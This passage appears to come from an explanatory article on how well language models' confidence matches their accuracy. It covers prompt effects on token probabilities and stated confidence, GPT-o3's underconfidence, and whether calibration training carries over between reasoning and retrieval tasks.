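The chat models' error looks more like insensitivity than lack of information. Their guesses at the age at death were nearly as good as possible, so they had a reasonable idea of when people die, but they did not use that knowledge to lower their confidence when the target was narrow. A model could conceivably know the most likely age without knowing how widely ages are spread around it, but the reasoning models' results make that less plausible as a general explanation. Claude Sonnet 3.7 showed almost no sign of reciting the tables, and its coefficient was only 0.180.

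All eleven models received the same prompt, and all but GPT-o3 ran at temperature 0, a setting that makes a model give nearly the same output each time. The large differences between them therefore come from the models themselves. The effect of a different prompt on the coefficients is unknown.

### One answer, several confidence scores

The way researchers measure confidence can also change the direction of the bias. When Kim and Kang placed different text before the same answers, the token probabilities switched from underconfident to overconfident. Their average ECE barely changed, from 0.309 after the bare question to 0.308 after the prompt that had produced the answers.

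The prompt also changed how the token probabilities ranked the answers. Averaged over the 20 combinations of model and question set, their AUROC was 0.57 after the bare question and 0.76 after the original prompt. The models' verbal statements scored 0.70, so they looked like a better guide to which answers were right than the token probabilities after the bare question, but a worse one than those after the original prompt. A simple rescaling of the probabilities can't explain the change, because it would leave the order of the answers unchanged. Kim and Kang found the same shift in four larger models with up to 72 billion parameters.

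Some of the effect came from comparing unlike tasks. When the prompt asked only for a short guess, without mentioning confidence, the results were much closer to those from the original prompt. Underconfidence measured with the bare question is probably an artefact of the method, because that question leaves room for longer replies. The overconfidence measured after the original prompt is better evidence of miscalibration, because the model chose the answer under that prompt.

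Stated confidence also depends on the prompt, though apparently less. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) varied the confidence scale and the key word in the request, such as "probability" or "certainty". Stated confidence scored 0.913 under these changes on a measure where higher means more stable, and 0.986 when only the wording of the request for an answer changed. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that models are more confident in an answer when the prompt presents it as their own.

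A model's bias score depends partly on how the prompt is worded. GPT-o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro received the same instructions, so comparing their scores is fair under those instructions. GPT-o3's 15-point underconfidence on science questions is a less general result, because another wording might give 10 or 20 points.

### Does calibration training carry over to other tasks?

*Confidence is Not Universal*, a 2026 paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, found that training a model to report better probabilities on one kind of task helps on some other tasks but not all. This suggests that a model's overconfidence is not a single fault. Training on one reasoning task often improved calibration on other reasoning tasks, with accuracy the same or better. Training on tasks that involve finding or copying information helped on similar tasks but not on reasoning. Training across the two families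 made both calibration and accuracy worse.

The range of difficulty could explain part of this failure. Suppose a model is trained on tasks where it is right half the time, and it learns only to lower its stated confidence to about 50%. On tasks where it is right 90% of the time, it will be 40 points underconfident, even if the new tasks differ only in being easier. A model that had learned to recognise difficulty wouldn't have this problem.

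Difficulty does not explain why accuracy fell or why the remedy worked. The researchers separated doubt about the reasoning from doubt about whether the model had found the right evidence. When the training data included that distinction, calibration again carried over between the families. This suggests that a model can misjudge its reasoning and its evidence separately, and could be overconfident about one and underconfident about the other on questions of equal difficulty.
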